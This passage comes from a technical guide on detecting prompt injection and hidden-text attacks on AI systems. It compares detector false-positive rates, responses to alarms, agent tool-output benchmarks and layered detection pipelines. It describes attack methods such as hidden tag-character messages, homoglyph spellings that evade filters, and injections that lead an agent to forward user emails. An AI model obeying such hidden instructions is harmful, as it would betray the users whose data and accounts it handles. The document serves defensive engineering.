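| 0 of 10 (emoji reviews, assumed) | 0% | 0% to 27.8% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 0 of 40,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.01% |

The test shows that the scanner has a problem with Hebrew, because the scanner blocked two harmless texts for the same identifiable reason. But the test can't show how large that problem is or rule out a problem with emojis. Louck and colleagues expect adjustments to reduce the false positive rate for real sellers to 2% or less, but 50 samples couldn't confirm this even if the adjusted scanner flagged none of them. The last row shows how much text is needed to demonstrate a rate as low as the narrow detector's.

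They also list the alterations their scanner handles, with ticks for Cyrillic and Greek homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width letters. The list doesn't include how many examples of each they tried, so it doesn't provide a miss rate.

### Log, clean, review or block

The cost of an error depends on what the application does after an alarm.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is correct |
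|---|---|---|
| Log and continue | The user notices nothing | The attack reaches the model, but the operator can investigate later |
| Clean and continue | The user may lose characters that mattered | The model doesn't receive the hidden text |
| Ask for review | Somebody has to wait and somebody has to check | The attack fails if the reviewer recognises it |
| Block | The user can't complete the task | The attack fails |

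A less disruptive response to suspicious prompts can justify a broader detector. Suppose a missed attack does 10 units of harm and blocking a harmless prompt does 1. The narrow detector then leads to 2,100 units of harm and the broad one to 10,490. If the application instead deletes the suspicious characters and continues, a false alarm might do only 0.1 units of harm. The total is then 2,010 units for the narrow detector and 1,499 for the broad one. This assumes that cleaning stops an attack as reliably as blocking does, which is reasonable for a message in tag characters. It isn't true of a disguised word, because cleaning makes the word easier for the model to read. Cleaning also does more than 0.1 units of harm if it damages a Persian word or a Russian name.

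Logging alone doesn't stop attacks, but it is useful for a new rule. It shows the operator how often the rule fires on normal traffic, as the baseline did in Microsoft's email study, before the rule's mistakes affect any users.

At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need about 182 hours to check everything the broad detector flags in a million prompts, compared with 15 hours for the narrow one. The reviewer also needs to see the code points or the decoded message, not just the text on screen.

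Using two thresholds can save time. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) discusses a classifier that leaves uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a person. The application could block prompts that score above 0.9, allow those below 0.1, and send the rest for review. This works only if the detector's mistakes fall between the thresholds. In the DeBERTa run described above, only about 5% of the difficult benign prompts did, while nearly a third scored above 0.9 and would be blocked without review.

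### When one alarm stops a whole task

Blocking does more harm when an AI agent performs a task in several steps, because one false alarm can stop the whole task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking jobs. The agent's tools returned 339 harmless outputs, or about 3.5 per task. A detector called PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs but would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. It gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming only that the password had been updated, so raising the threshold would hardly help.

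False alarm rates on harmless emails and web pages did not predict the rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 1.2% of emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of the tool outputs. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to do so on another benchmark for agents, so a test on one set of tool outputs is at least a rough guide to results on others.

Some detectors did much better. One from Horizon-Labs flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and caught 82.2% of the injections when Liu set its threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. Prompt Guard 2, which missed most of the attacks in PIDS-Bench, caught 69.4% at the same false positive rate. Liu chose each threshold on the test data, so the detection rates are somewhat higher than they would be in use.

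### Combining several checks

An operator who runs several checks also has to decide how many must agree. Suppose a code-point rule misses 20% of attacks, a guard model misses 30%, and each flags 1% of harmless prompts. If their errors are independent, the combinations work as follows:

| Flag a prompt if | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either check flags it | 6% | 2% |
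| Both checks flag it | 44% | 0.01% |

In practice, the rule's errors and the guard's errors are unlikely to be independent. A badly copied page may contain stray joiners that trigger the rule and fragmented words that lead the guard to misclassify it, so requiring both to flag a page would cause more false alarms than suggested by the table.

Giving the checks different jobs is often better. The code-point rule can find and decode a hidden message, and the guard can then assess the decoded text. The system would block an order to forward the user's emails, but not the remains of a broken flag emoji. Checks that need little compute should generally run first, so that more demanding ones such as OCR run only when needed.

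### An English support chat

In a support chat, customers write short messages, mostly in English. Jacob and colleagues point out that prompt injection is unlikely in ordinary chat, because users have little reason to attack themselves. The main risks are jailbreaks in disguised spelling and hidden text that a customer pastes in without knowing it. A reasonable order of checks is:

1. Keep the original message and scan its code points. Delete tag characters outside the three British flags, and decode them and any long run of zero-width characters.
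2. Look for words that mix Latin letters with Cyrillic or Greek ones, and compare the skeletons of all words with those of the filter's keywords.
3. Calculate characters per token to find ciphers and other encodings that use ordinary letters.
4. Give the guard model the original, a fully cleaned copy and any decoded message.
5. Block the message if the guard finds harmful content in any of these versions. If only the earlier checks found something, log it and let the chat continue without the tag characters.

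If the chatbot can only answer questions, a missed attack may lead to no more than an embarrassing reply, so the narrow detector is probably the better choice. If the chatbot can issue refunds or change an address, the operator can keep the same threshold for conversation and require confirmation before those actions.

The false alarms fall mainly on customers who don't write standard English, which the overall false positive rate can hide. Suppose 990,000 harmless messages are in English and the detector flags 0.1% of them, while 10,000 are in other languages and it flags 20% of those. The overall rate is only 0.3%, but two thirds of the false alarms affect the 1% of messages that aren't in English. Customers who paste error logs or serial numbers may have similar trouble with the third check. These people came to the chat because they had a problem, so if it blocks their message, it should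 at least offer them a way to reach an employee.

### A multilingual document assistant

A document assistant reads long files that other people wrote, in many languages. Prompt injection is the main risk here, and unusual characters are much more common in harmless text, so the order needs to be different:

1. Extract the text and keep the original file. If the assistant can send emails or change files, draw the pages with their own fonts and compare the OCR result with the extracted text.
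2. Identify the language of each passage from its visible letters.
3. Delete and decode stray tag characters. Decode long runs of zero-width characters, but keep the joiners, selectors and direction marks that the script permits.
4. Check for mixed scripts word by word, and use the result only to select passages for closer inspection. Map look-alike letters only in the copy for the detector.
5. Run the guard on overlapping segments, with a separate threshold for each language.
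6. Leave a suspicious passage out of the model's input, tell the user where it is, and continue with the rest. Ask for confirmation before the assistant sends, pays for or deletes anything.

The fourth and fifth steps should not lead to an automatic block, because guards make many more errors on unusual spelling. Even HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which its developers trained on altered Russian text, flagged 13.9% of altered benign requests. Leaving out one passage does less damage than rejecting the file, but only if the user knows it was left out, because a contract summary that silently omits a clause could be worse than no summary.

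False alarms add up over a long document. If a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of segments, and the errors are independent, a document with 100 segments has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The operator should therefore set a limit on the false-alarm rate per document and calculate the rate per segment from it.

False alarms mostly burden people who read or write Persian, Hindi, Hebrew and other languages that use invisible characters or that the guard's developers tested less. The person who has to deal with an alarm often didn't write the text and may not know what triggered it. Based on the confidence intervals above, the operator should probably collect at least 1,000 harmless passages in each language before setting its threshold, and far more if the false-alarm limit is well below 1%. Until the operator has them, the assistant should only log the guard's alarms in that language and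 rely on the confirmation step to prevent serious damage.
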